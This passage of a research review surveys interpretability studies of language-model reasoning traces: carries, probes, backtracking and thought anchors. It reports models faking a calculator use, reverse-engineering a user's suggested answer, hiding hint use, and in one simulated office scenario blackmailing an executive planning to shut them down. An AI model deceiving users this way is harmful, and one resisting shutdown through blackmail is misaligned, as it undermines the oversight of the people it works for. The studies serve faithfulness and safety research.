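
The previous result, s_{t−1}, is the token the model has just written, so it is already in the residual stream at the current position. The model still has to find x_t in the prompt. In a two-layer model trained on this task, the first-layer attention head attends to the marker that ends the list. If the list has L items, the marker is at position L + 1 and the current token is at position L + t. Subtracting the marker's position from the current position and adding 1 gives t. The second-layer head attends to position t and copies x_t, and the last MLP combines it with s_{t−1}.

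Cabannes and colleagues call this mechanism an iteration head. The model still made no mistakes when they let the two heads attend only to these positions, but its accuracy fell almost to chance when they blocked either head from its position. The lookup also works for other tasks. A model trained to copy lists learned the odd-or-even task perfectly after they retrained only its last MLP.

A one-layer model also learned to write correct steps for this task, so an iteration head isn't the only solution. It is unclear how closely large models follow this scheme, because their written steps rarely line up one-to-one with items in the prompt.

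### Changing a written number

In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on long multiplication. The model was almost always right when it wrote out its steps, but without them it began to struggle at three-digit numbers and failed completely on larger ones.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the text causes the answer by changing one number in the model's working, deleting everything after it and letting the model continue. In the example above, they changed the first carry from 2 to 4. The model then answered 59471, the result of correct arithmetic with the wrong carry. They compare written numbers to variables in a computer program, since later steps use whatever value the variable holds.

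Such edits also worked on a second task, finding the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers. They failed more often in multiplication, mostly in easy steps where one number is 0 or 1. For example, Zhu and colleagues changed a carry from 0 to 9 while the model was working out 7967 × 1000 digit by digit. The next digit changed as expected, but the model still gave the correct result for the whole step. It had apparently copied 7967 and added the zeros, so the digit-by-digit working neither caused this result nor described how the model got it.

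The model also doesn't need words like "digit" and "carry." Removing them from the training examples, so that only numbers and symbols remained, hardly affected its accuracy. Zhu and colleagues then trained the model to replace the digit and carry in each line with a single vector, and it multiplied about as well as before.

This compression has a limit. In the grid task, the model normally makes one comparison and one addition for each value it stores. When Zhu and colleagues merged neighbouring values, the model had to do up to three times as much work between stored values. It still handled one- and two-digit values well, but its accuracy on larger ones fell almost to zero. Written steps therefore help only if each is small enough for the model to compute before it writes the next.

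A written step also passes on more than its words and numbers, because later tokens can attend to the model's hidden states at that step. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes an experiment that copied single hidden states from a model's written reasoning into a run where the model had to answer immediately. On average, 17 per cent of the states from Llama 3.1 8B and 28 per cent of those from Qwen 2.5 7B produced the right answer.

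### When the model writes in its own way

Zhu and colleagues had trained their model on this procedure, so it is unsurprising that the model followed its written steps. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studied addition in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose open model that explains its steps in its own words. Dalton blocked the model from attending to a sentence that uses a carry, such as one adding 2 + 4 + 1. This changed the corresponding digit hardly more often than blocking a random sentence did.

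The model may have recovered the carry from the previous sentence, which usually computes it. When Dalton blocked both sentences, the digit changed clearly more often than after blocking a random pair. The text as a whole may therefore still matter even if a model can do without one sentence. The evidence about carries in particular is weaker, because blocking the pair also changed other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing.

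Dalton found it much harder to change a carry inside the model. Dalton could read carries from the hidden states with probes, but activation patching on 64 pairs of sums with opposite carries never produced the answer expected from the changed carry. A method that learns which part of the hidden state to swap succeeded in at most 12.5 per cent of cases. The carry may be spread over many positions, or Dalton may have intervened in the wrong places.

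Dalton also took versions of the model from three stages of training and had them answer from each other's written reasoning. All three got more sums right when using the reasoning written by the final version, taken after reinforcement learning. When given the same reasoning, they did about equally well. The later training had evidently improved the model's written reasoning more than its ability to use that reasoning.

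### A square root, a cosine and a hint

In these experiments, researchers change the text and see how the answer changes. To find out whether the text describes the model's computation, they have to examine how the model produces a written step. Lindsey and colleagues drew attribution graphs for three such steps by Claude 3.5 Haiku.

In the first case, the model needed the square root of 0.64 and wrote 0.8. The graph shows that it worked out the square root of 64, so the text matches the computation.

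In the second case, the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none, and gave a number. The graph shows no sign of a calculation. Lindsey and colleagues call this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making a statement without regard for whether it is true. They can't rule out a calculation that the graph misses, and the guess may not be entirely random, since the cosine of a random angle is most likely to be close to 1 or −1.

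In the third problem, the model had to multiply the same cosine by 5, but the user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. This time the model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. In the graph for the "8", features for "4" lead back to the user's hint, and features for "5" lead back to the prompt and to the model's own words "Multiplying this by 5". These features, together with features for dividing by 5, activate a group of features that Lindsey and colleagues label "4 / 5 → 0.8", which promotes "8". The model had calculated the number that would lead to the user's answer and presented it as the cosine.

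Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or division by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the answer the user suggested, the model's working changed to arrive at the new one. This suggests that 0.8 was not just a rough calculation of the true cosine, which is about 0.755 (in radians). In the square-root problem, the model gave the correct answer whatever the user suggested, although its working sometimes backtracked along the way.

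The working in the third case may cause the final answer even though it doesn't describe how the model found 0.8. After writing 0.8, the model could read it back and multiply it by 5 to get 4. Someone who checked only whether the answer depends on the text might wrongly conclude that the text accurately describes the model's reasoning.

The graphs don't show why the model used the hint, because they leave out how the model computes which tokens to attend to. Lindsey and colleagues also built these problems with a clear idea of what they would find, so we can't infer from them how common such reasoning is.

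### Answers that come before the reasoning

Researchers had already found mismatches between models' written reasoning and how they reach their answers by studying behaviour alone. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) cites three such studies. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that models justify biased answers with convincing but misleading reasoning. The same year, Lanham and colleagues cut written reasoning short or inserted mistakes to see whether the answer got worse. In 2025, Chen and colleagues put hints in test questions and found that models disclosed using them less than 20 per cent of the time.

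Cox and colleagues looked for the answer in the hidden state just before the reasoning begins. They gave five Gemma and Qwen models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, four kinds of yes-or-no question. For each kind, they subtracted the average hidden state before a "no" from the average before a "yes", and used the resulting direction as a probe. The probe's score below is the chance that it ranks a random "yes" question above a random "no" question, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Both columns are averages over the five models:

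| Question | Gain in accuracy from written reasoning | Probe's score before the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Does a statement contain an anachronism? | 1 point | 0.996 |
| Is a social interaction acceptable? | 0 points | 0.996 |
| Is a statement about sport plausible? | 9 points | 0.91 |
| Does a conclusion follow from the premises? | 10 points | 0.75 |

The answer was easiest to predict on tasks where reasoning didn't help, as we would expect if the models had already computed it. But this pattern held only roughly. Reasoning helped about as much with sport as with logic, yet the sport answers were much easier to predict. Of the five models on the logic task, the one that gained most from reasoning also had the highest probe score.

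Adding the probe's direction to the hidden states often reversed the answer, and the written reasoning sometimes changed to fit. In one case, the model justified the wrong answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, it stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. Because Cox and colleagues steered the model throughout its response, they may have partly pushed it directly towards the final word. Steering had little effect in the one reasoning-trained model they tried.

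Two further tests check separately whether a model needs its written reasoning and whether that reasoning can cause its answer. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most a fifth of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But replacing it with misleading reasoning changed more than half the answers about anachronisms in every model. The models didn't need written reasoning to answer the anachronism questions, but they still followed it when it was present.

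*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) identifies a weakness in tests that use altered reasoning. When models read a finished chain of reasoning, they tend to follow its stated answer instead of retracing its steps, so an edit that includes a new conclusion may only test whether the model copies it. Zhu and colleagues avoided this by deleting everything after the number they changed. The same study found that when models wrote their own reasoning, fewer than 5 per cent of the answers they eventually got right were available after the first step.

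### Recall questions and hard problems

Reasoning-trained models write much longer text, so more of it could come after the answer is settled. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) predicted the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B from successive points in the models' reasoning. They did this in three ways: with a probe that reads all the hidden states so far, by cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer, and by having another language model judge from the text whether an answer had emerged.

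On MMLU-Redux, which consists largely of recall questions, the first two methods were accurate from the start, well before the text revealed the answer. When asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence in the same option was over 90 per cent from the beginning. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved as the reasoning progressed.

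Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly the probe and the text reader gained accuracy. A large difference means that the probe could predict the answer before the text reader could. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on the harder GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it fell less, from 0.435 to 0.227.

Difficulty also depends on the model. On the same MMLU-Redux questions, the probe started near chance for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1 and improved sharply only in the second half of the model's reasoning. The full model may remember facts that the small one has to work out.

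Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut the reasoning of three open models after every sentence and made the model answer. The model's confidence in its final answer usually jumped at a single sentence, and the position of that sentence depended more on the type of model than on the task. On average, the jump came after 13 to 23 per cent of the reasoning in Gemma 4 26B and after 43 to 68 per cent in GPT-OSS 20B, depending on the task. However, they excluded every question that the model got right without reasoning. This removes many of the easy questions on which Boppana and colleagues found the earliest answers, so the two results can both be true.

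Scalena and colleagues call the text after the jump epiphenomenal, meaning that it has no effect on the answer. They tested this on GPT-OSS 20B by slightly changing numbers in its solutions to competition problems. In one condition, they cut the text at the jump and changed numbers before it. In the other, they kept the whole text and changed only numbers after the jump:

| Share of numbers changed | Answer unchanged, edits before the jump | Answer unchanged, edits after it |
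|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text matters more, but changing half of the later numbers still altered 28 per cent of the answers. The later text can therefore influence the answer even if the model no longer needs it.

### A decision or a first guess

An answer that researchers can decode early may only be a guess, which the model then tests in writing. Boppana and colleagues describe a case in which R1 was asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe reached 90 per cent confidence in an answer that is right only for Python 2. R1 later wrote about the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to the correct answer.

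Scalena and colleagues found such guesses in many mathematics problems. Before the jump, GPT-OSS 20B often favoured a different answer, with an average probability of 0.69, and later dropped it. High confidence alone therefore does not show that a model has decided. Boppana and colleagues' probe is well calibrated, so when it predicts an answer with 90 per cent confidence, the model's final answer should differ about one time in ten. Those cases alone could make written reasoning worthwhile.

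This objection has less force for 215 of R1's 522 MMLU-Redux responses, in which the probe's confidence started at 90 per cent or higher and never fell below that level. But the model may have checked its guess in these responses and found it correct, which the probe could not distinguish from reasoning for show. One way to tell them apart would be to give a model a wrong first guess and see whether its reasoning corrects it. Cox and colleagues came close to this by steering a model towards a wrong answer, but they continued steering it towards that answer while it reasoned.

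A probe can also pick up a word that the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, used puzzles in which Qwen3.5-4B discusses several candidates before choosing one. They trained two probes on the hidden state just before the model first named a wrong candidate. One predicted the candidate about to appear with 97 per cent accuracy, compared with 23 per cent by chance. The other predicted the final answer with 22 per cent accuracy, barely above the 19 per cent expected by chance.

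But upcoming words don't explain every early answer. When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions with a probe like Boppana and colleagues', they could predict the final answer well above chance before the model had mentioned any option. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80 per cent of the time and the correct one only 12 per cent, so it wasn't just detecting which option was right. They couldn't determine why the results differed so much from those on the puzzles, because the model, task and type of probe had all changed.

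In an exploratory experiment on the puzzles, researchers replaced the hidden state just before one candidate's name with the state from just before another's. The model then named the other candidate in 70 per cent of cases, but the swap had almost no effect on its final answer, which changed in 0.5 per cent of cases, compared with 0.3 per cent without the swap.

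## Backtracking and checking in reasoning-trained models

When asked for three prime numbers that add up to 100, one reasoning-trained model settles on 2, 19 and 79. It then writes "Wait, but just to make sure there are no other combinations" and looks for a combination without 2. Three odd numbers can't add up to 100, so it returns to the same answer. It doesn't find other combinations that include 2, such as 2, 31 and 67.

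Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) use this trace in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* to study backtracking, in which a model reconsiders a step or answer it has already written. Backtracking can correct a mistake, but here the model only confirmed what it had written.

### A direction from the base model

The model in this example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, is Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked whether its backtracking relies on anything already in the base model, the original Llama, in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*.

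They had GPT-4o mark the backtracking passages in 300 of the fine-tuned model's traces and ran the base model on the same traces. They averaged the base model's layer-10 hidden states over the tokens 8 to 13 places before each passage, usually near the start of the previous sentence. They then subtracted the average hidden state over the traces as a whole to get a steering vector.

Adding this vector to the fine-tuned model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. A vector computed from the fine-tuned model's own hidden states worked about as well and pointed in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of 0.74). Neither vector made the base model backtrack.

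The layer-10 vector seems to represent something more abstract than the word "Wait", and later layers of the fine-tuned model seem to turn it into backtracking. Ward and colleagues multiplied the vector by the unembedding matrix to check whether it directly raises the score of "Wait", and found no clear boost for "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did boost these words directly, but steered the model less well.

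It is unclear what the direction represents. It is active in most of the text, often where the model doesn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracks when the direction is inactive. Adding random noise also made the model write "Wait" somewhat more often, though the increase was much smaller than with the vector. Ward and colleagues suspect that the direction is one of several influences on backtracking. They studied only one pair of models.

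Troitskii and colleagues found features in the fine-tuned model that raise or lower the probability of "wait". Boosting one of them during the prime-number problem made the model return to its initial approach, and boosting another made it repeatedly express uncertainty. They also steered the model with four features, one at a time, on 100 problems from MATH. The output became 21 to 45 per cent longer, but accuracy stayed close to the original 81 per cent with three of the features and fell to 61 per cent with the fourth.

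### What reasoning training adds

If base models already have some of the parts, training may mainly teach them when to use these parts. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by building hybrids of a base model and its reasoning-trained version.

They sorted the trained model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning, such as checking a result, and trained a steering vector for each kind in the base model. The base model then wrote the solution. Wherever the two models disagreed about the next token, the trained model's hidden state determined which vector to add. The measure of success was

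share of gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (trained − base)

where each term is a model's accuracy on mathematics problems. The hybrids recovered about 76 per cent of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11 per cent for distilled models, which learn from another model's reasoning. Part of this difference could come from the choice of base models. However, two of the trained models share the base model Qwen2.5-32B, and there the hybrids recovered about 68 per cent for reinforcement learning and 20 per cent for distillation.

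In the reinforcement-learning pairs, the hybrids steered only about 5 to 12 per cent of tokens. For two of these pairs, choosing the kind of reasoning at random reduced the recovered share from about 77 per cent to between 20 and 28 per cent. Replacing the vectors with random directions made the hybrids worse than the base models.

This supports the paper's title for models trained with reinforcement learning, although the hybrid uses the trained model at every token. The base model can carry out the steps when something else selects which kind of step to take. The title fits distilled models less well, and the hybrid recovered essentially nothing for one of them, Ward and colleagues' model.

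The two results are compatible if distillation builds a new mechanism that uses a direction already present in the base model. The base model would lack that mechanism, which would explain why steering didn't make it backtrack. Venhoff and colleagues also acknowledge that their method may have failed to find suitable vectors for distilled models.

### Comparing a result with the target

A model has to detect that something is wrong to backtrack usefully. This detection is easiest to study when the prompt states the target result, as in the number game Countdown, where the player might have to combine 20, 14 and 40 to make 28.

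Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on this game by reinforcement learning. The model came to write every attempt in the same form, with "(not 28)" after 40 − 14 − 20 and "(this works)" after 40 × 14 / 20, so the researchers knew exactly where each check took place.

Just before the model writes "this" or "not", 33 of its 576 attention heads give at least a tenth of their attention to the target number in the prompt. Most of these heads are in the first half of the model. When the result matches the target, they activate MLP neurons in the second half that promote words like "success". The logit lens shows such words after a correct attempt and Chinese words for "does not conform" after a wrong one.

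Lee and colleagues switched off the 33 heads in 300 cases where the model had found and recognised a solution. The model then almost always rejected the correct solution and went on searching. Switching off just three heads, all in layer 17, had nearly the same effect and deactivated most of the "success" neurons. Switching off only those neurons made the word "this" less likely, but it remained the model's top choice.

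The three heads are only part of the mechanism, since switching off different small sets of heads, selected by other methods, also disabled the check. The base model seems to have a similar mechanism. When it played the game after seeing five worked examples, switching off its heads that attend to the target also disrupted the check, but the three heads mattered less. Lee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads.

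Checking was harder to disable in a distilled 14-billion-parameter version of R1. With 351 of its 1,920 attention heads switched off, the model usually marked a correct solution as wrong, then wrote "Wait" and corrected itself. Removing so many heads could disrupt much more than checking, so this is weak evidence that the larger model uses the same mechanism.

### Probes for a correct answer

In most problems, the model has no target number to compare its answer with. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether hidden states still indicate that an answer is correct. They split the traces of six reasoning-trained models into passages, each containing an intermediate answer, and trained a probe on the last hidden state of each passage.

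For the distilled Llama 8B model on MATH problems, the probe scored a correct answer above a wrong one 84 per cent of the time. It also had some success at predicting correctness before the model had written the answer. Probes transferred well between two sets of mathematics problems but less reliably between mathematics and logic. For example, a probe trained on school mathematics ranked answers to logic questions correctly only 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

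Like Dong and colleagues' probes, this one may partly detect how hard a problem is. A stricter test would compare right and wrong answers to the same problem.

Zhang and colleagues also used the probe to stop the Llama model's reasoning once an intermediate answer scored above 0.85. This reduced token use by about 24 per cent, and accuracy fell from 88.6 to 88.2 per cent. The model therefore often keeps reasoning after its hidden states already indicate that an answer is correct. Either it makes little use of this information, or something else also influences when it stops.

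### Confidence and the next "Wait"

In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied what happens just after a model proposes an answer. They tested Olmo 3, Qwen 3 and a distilled version of R1, all with 32 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. In 84 to 89 per cent of traces, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but it proposed it five to nine times on average. These figures leave out traces that ended without an answer, where the model may have been less settled.

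To measure confidence, the researchers added a sentence after each proposal that asks for a number from 0 to 9. They read off the probability p(k) of each digit k and calculated

stated confidence = Σ k · p(k)

They then computed two steering vectors. The confidence direction is the average hidden state at the end of this sentence when confidence was high, minus the average when it was low. The commitment direction is the average hidden state at the final proposal in a trace, minus the average at earlier proposals. A word like "Wait" or "But" follows more than half of earlier proposals and less than 2 per cent of final ones.

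The table shows how far apart the results were when Cheng and colleagues added each direction and when they subtracted it:

| Model | Probability of backtracking, confidence direction | Probability of backtracking, commitment direction | Stated confidence, confidence direction | Stated confidence, commitment direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
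| R1 distilled | 0.74 | 0.81 | 6.1 | 0.6 |

Adding the confidence direction made backtracking less likely by about as much as adding the commitment direction did, but the commitment direction had little effect on stated confidence. The two directions are almost at right angles.

One explanation is that confidence influences whether the model continues, while the commitment direction acts closer to the choice of the next word. Logit lens results for Olmo fit this explanation. The confidence direction runs from words like "questionable" to words like "flawless", and the commitment direction runs from "However" to the start of the marker that ends the reasoning.

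Confidence tends to rise during a trace, so the confidence direction might only represent the model's position in the trace. To test this, Cheng and colleagues recomputed the direction from high- and low-confidence proposals at similar positions. The recomputed direction kept 89 per cent of the original's effect on backtracking.

Steering doesn't show how much the models normally rely on the direction. In Olmo and Qwen, hidden states further along this direction were more likely to belong to a final proposal, but the distilled model showed no such correlation. Models also sometimes stop without being confident, for instance after writing that they have already spent a lot of time on the problem.

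### Shorter and longer traces

In one example, the distilled model had worked out that a lunch paid for with 140 quarters and six twenty-dollar bills cost $155. Without steering, it gave this answer and stopped. When the researchers subtracted the confidence direction, it proposed $155 again, reread the problem and wrote "Wait, hold on, let me think again".

Continuous steering after a non-final proposal had a large effect on response length. On average over the three models, adding the confidence direction shortened the rest of the response by 1,323 tokens and removed about four proposals, while subtracting it added 2,511 tokens and nearly five proposals. Accuracy changed by at most 1.2 percentage points, but the researchers had selected these steering strengths partly because they preserved accuracy. At three times the selected positive strength, Qwen's responses became longer and its accuracy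 fell by 13.6 points.

Weak steering from the start shortened responses by 8 to 20 per cent and lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 points. Olmo's accuracy on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, fell from 81 to 76 per cent, but there were only 30 problems, so this could be chance. When steering began after 5,000 tokens, average accuracy stayed within a point of normal, but responses were only 3 to 10 per cent shorter. Cheng and colleagues suggest that raising confidence too early stops the model from reconsidering steps that later reasoning depends on.

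### Changing an answer without words

A model can also change its answer without writing anything. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied Huginn-0125, a looped transformer with 3.5 billion parameters that can run the same four layers many times before it answers. It was trained with varying numbers of loops, so its final layers can turn the hidden state after any loop into a genuine prediction.

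The researchers gave the model 260 multiple-choice questions and recorded its preferred option after each of 30 loops. They counted a case as backtracking if one option led for at least three loops in a row, and another later led for at least three and was the model's final choice. When asked what starfish are classified as, for example, the model first favoured "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm".

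The model backtracked in 32 per cent of cases, and its accuracy was 34 per cent higher in those cases than in the rest. In 72 per cent of the cases with backtracking, the option it abandoned was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question. Cui and Ye conclude that the model first matches words superficially and then corrects itself.

Backtracking may not have caused the accuracy gain, because the questions on which the model changes its answer may differ from the others in many ways. The new answer was correct only 52 per cent of the time. The definition of backtracking also doesn't require any option to have a clear lead, so some switches may happen while the model is still almost undecided between the four options.

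The 32 per cent figure cannot be compared with how often "Wait" appears in written reasoning, because Cui and Ye count only changes of answer, and models often write "Wait" and then return to the same answer.

### How often rechecking corrects an error

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) counted how often reasoning-trained models changed their answers while working on mathematics problems. They compared each proposed answer with the one before it in 3,427 traces from each of eight models. More than 90 per cent of the passages between two proposals left the answer unchanged. The share that turned a wrong answer into a right one was mostly below 2 per cent.

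The text after the first proposed answer made up 17 to 48 per cent of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones, where correction would be more useful.

These low rates arise partly because many first answers are already right. Cheng and colleagues looked at a more informative group of questions, on which a model's traces had included both right and wrong answers. They had the models continue from individual proposals, with and without steering:

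| Model | Steering | Wrong proposals that ended right | Right proposals that ended wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Less confident | 18% | 9% |
| | None | 16% | 7% |
| | More confident | 11% | 4% |
| Qwen 3 | Less confident | 18% | 13% |
| | None | 16% | 12% |
| | More confident | 15% | 12% |
| R1 distilled | Less confident | 19% | 13% |
| | None | 17% | 9% |
| | More confident | 14% | 6% |

Even here, the models recovered from only about one in six wrong proposals. Lowering their confidence led them to correct a few more wrong answers but also to change some right answers to wrong ones, which helps explain why much longer traces hardly changed accuracy. The differences are small, and each row is based on only 40 to 68 proposals of each kind.

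Both studies start counting only after the model has proposed an answer, so they miss earlier corrections, such as when a model notices and fixes a wrong sign halfway through a calculation. Backtracking may be most useful for these corrections, so the figures don't show that it is useless in general.

Traces with frequent rechecking can also make useful training data. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on traces cut off after either the first or the sixth proposed answer, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Models trained on the longer traces scored about 4 points higher in accuracy, but almost all of the gain came from better first answers. Kang and colleagues suggest that the longer traces show several ways to solve the same problem.

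The word "Wait" is also more than a stylistic habit, since Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realisations occur almost only in responses where their probe's prediction of the final answer shifts a lot. But their results were inconsistent on whether these events happen at the same point in the trace as the shifts. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026), a study of 6,000 traces from Qwen3-8B, suggests looking at the pattern of backtracking over time. It treats a few local corrections as healthy and repeated backtracking that clusters late in the trace as more worrying.

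## Measuring which steps of a long reasoning trace matter

A reasoning trace can contain hundreds of sentences, and each one depends on all those before it. A sentence that looks decisive may only carry out what an earlier one had already determined. Counting how often a model rechecks its answer doesn't show which sentences led to that answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) developed three ways to measure a sentence's influence. They call sentences with an outsized effect on the rest of the trace "thought anchors."

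### A problem about binary digits

One of their problems is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B first arrives at 5 × 4 = 20. This is one too many, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count.

In sentence 12 of the trace, the model writes that it should check whether a leading zero affects the count. In sentence 13, it suggests calculating the number's decimal value instead. That value is 419,430, which lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, so it needs 19 binary digits. The model finds a conflict with its earlier answer, repeats the calculation and suggests that leading zeros explain the difference.

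When Bogdan and colleagues had the model continue many times from each point, the share of correct answers fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and rose sharply only with sentence 13. A reader might instead choose sentence 12 as the turning point, because it names the mistake. They list five sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13 in other runs. Two of these runs ended in the right answer, including one that also began by converting the number to decimal. The other three ended in a wrong answer, even though one of them began by writing the first digit as 0110.

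### Resampling from a sentence

To measure the effect of a sentence Sᵢ, the researchers generate 100 continuations that keep it and 100 that start just before it, where the model writes some other sentence Tᵢ. Often Tᵢ only rephrases Sᵢ, which reveals little about what would happen without it. They therefore keep only continuations in which Tᵢ has a different meaning, judged by whether the two sentences' embeddings have a cosine similarity below 0.8. Then

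importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ differs from Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

A is the final answer when the model keeps Sᵢ, and A′ is the final answer when it writes Tᵢ. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different.

Bogdan and colleagues applied this to ten MATH problems that the model solves 25 to 75 per cent of the time, using one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences. GPT-4o sorted the sentences by function. Sentences that make a plan or express uncertainty, including backtracking, had the highest importance. Calculations scored lower, although they made up a third of the sentences. The pattern was similar in a distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

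An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, ranks calculations highest. It misses sentence 13 because the model has a plan by then but no decimal value yet. Scalena and colleagues also forced early answers and found that the largest jump in GPT-OSS 20B's confidence was typically 4.6 times the next largest. Such a jump shows when the model can give the answer, which may be long after the sentence that made that answer likely.

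### Receiver heads and blocked attention

Resampling treats the model as a black box. The other two methods look at how later sentences use earlier ones.

Bogdan and colleagues look for attention heads that concentrate on a few sentences. They average each head's attention between every pair of sentences, then average the attention each sentence receives from sentences at least four places later. Most heads spread this attention fairly evenly, but some have a few sharp peaks. The researchers compute each head's kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values lie far from the rest, and call the heads with the highest kurtosis receiver heads.

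Heads that are peaked on some problems tend to be peaked on others too (a correlation of 0.67 between two halves of the data). The 16 most peaked heads also tend to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60. The average is 0.45 for randomly chosen heads, so much of this agreement isn't specific to receiver heads.

Switching off the 512 heads with the most peaked attention, out of the model's 1,920, reduced its accuracy from 64 to 28 per cent. Switching off 512 heads that were mostly others from the same layers reduced it to 37 per cent. This suggests that receiver heads matter more than the average head, though the model needs many of the others too. With 256 heads switched off, the difference between the two conditions was too small to be conclusive.

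Attention alone doesn't show that one sentence affects another, so in the third method the researchers block all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and measure how much the model's predictions change for each token in later sentences. They again use the KL divergence, here between the predictions with and without blocking, and average its logarithm over the tokens in each later sentence.

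In the binary problem, blocking sentence 12 strongly affected the sentence where the model compares 19 with its earlier answer and the one where it suggests leading zeros as the explanation. Sentence 12 therefore seems to matter for how the model explains its mistake, even though it did not make the right answer more likely.

### How far the methods agree

Planning and uncertainty sentences score highly both in resampling and in attention from receiver heads. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) also found planning or reflection in many of the sentences that its receiver heads attend to strongly in a 7-billion-parameter model. Self-checking sentences also receive a lot of attention from receiver heads, but have low importance for the answer.

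For individual sentences, the agreement between methods is weak. Bogdan and colleagues measured the effect of one sentence on another by resampling and by blocking, and the two sets of results had an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five places apart. A sentence's receiver-head score had a correlation of 0.22 with its resampled effect on later sentences. The correlations were positive in nearly every trace. They consider the agreement between resampling and blocking substantial, since the two measure partly different things, but call the receiver-head correlation weak to moderate. All these correlations are too low for a method that needs less compute to replace resampling for judging a particular sentence.

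Each method also has its own distortions. A sentence's position affects its receiver-head score, because later sentences share the available attention with more earlier ones. Blocking attention puts the model into a state that never occurs in normal use.

Other measures don't always rank planning steps highest. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) masked parts of the reasoning and found that chains of calculation contributed most to the probability of the answer. This need not contradict the resampling results. The model can't read a calculated value that has been masked, but if it resamples from that point, it will often calculate the value again.

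### Sentences the model would not have written

Researchers often test written reasoning by inserting a sentence of their own. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can mislead. The researchers used a simulated office where a model learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as an expression of doubt.

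Some of these sentences were handwritten or came from other traces. Others came from the model itself, which continued the trace repeatedly until it produced a sentence with the intended meaning. Macar and colleagues call sentences that the model could plausibly have written at that point on-policy, and the rest off-policy. They compared the text just before and after each insertion:

| Source of the inserted sentence | Ignored | Acknowledged, plan kept | Plan changed |
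|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 25% | 11% | 65% |
| Another model | 26% | 10% | 64% |
| Same model, another trace | 28% | 10% | 62% |
| Resampled in place | 11% | 21% | 67% |

The model ignored resampled sentences less often than off-policy ones, but its immediate plan changed only slightly more often. The difference was much larger in the final decision. Off-policy sentences barely changed the blackmail rate, while resampled ones lowered it much more, in some cases to zero. A researcher who tried only handwritten doubts might wrongly conclude that doubt doesn't influence the decision.

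Some edits are still informative. When Zhu and colleagues changed a carry in a multiplication, the model used the new value, presumably because it had no other source for the carry. A general remark like "But I'm not sure" is much easier to ignore.

### Removed content that comes back

Deleting a sentence may have no effect because the model writes the same thing again later. To deal with this, Macar and colleagues resample from the deleted sentence, look for the closest match in the new text and, if it is similar enough, resample again from there. The number of rounds before the content stays away is the sentence's resilience. They then use only traces without the content to calculate

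importance++(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | every Tⱼ with j ≥ i differs from Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

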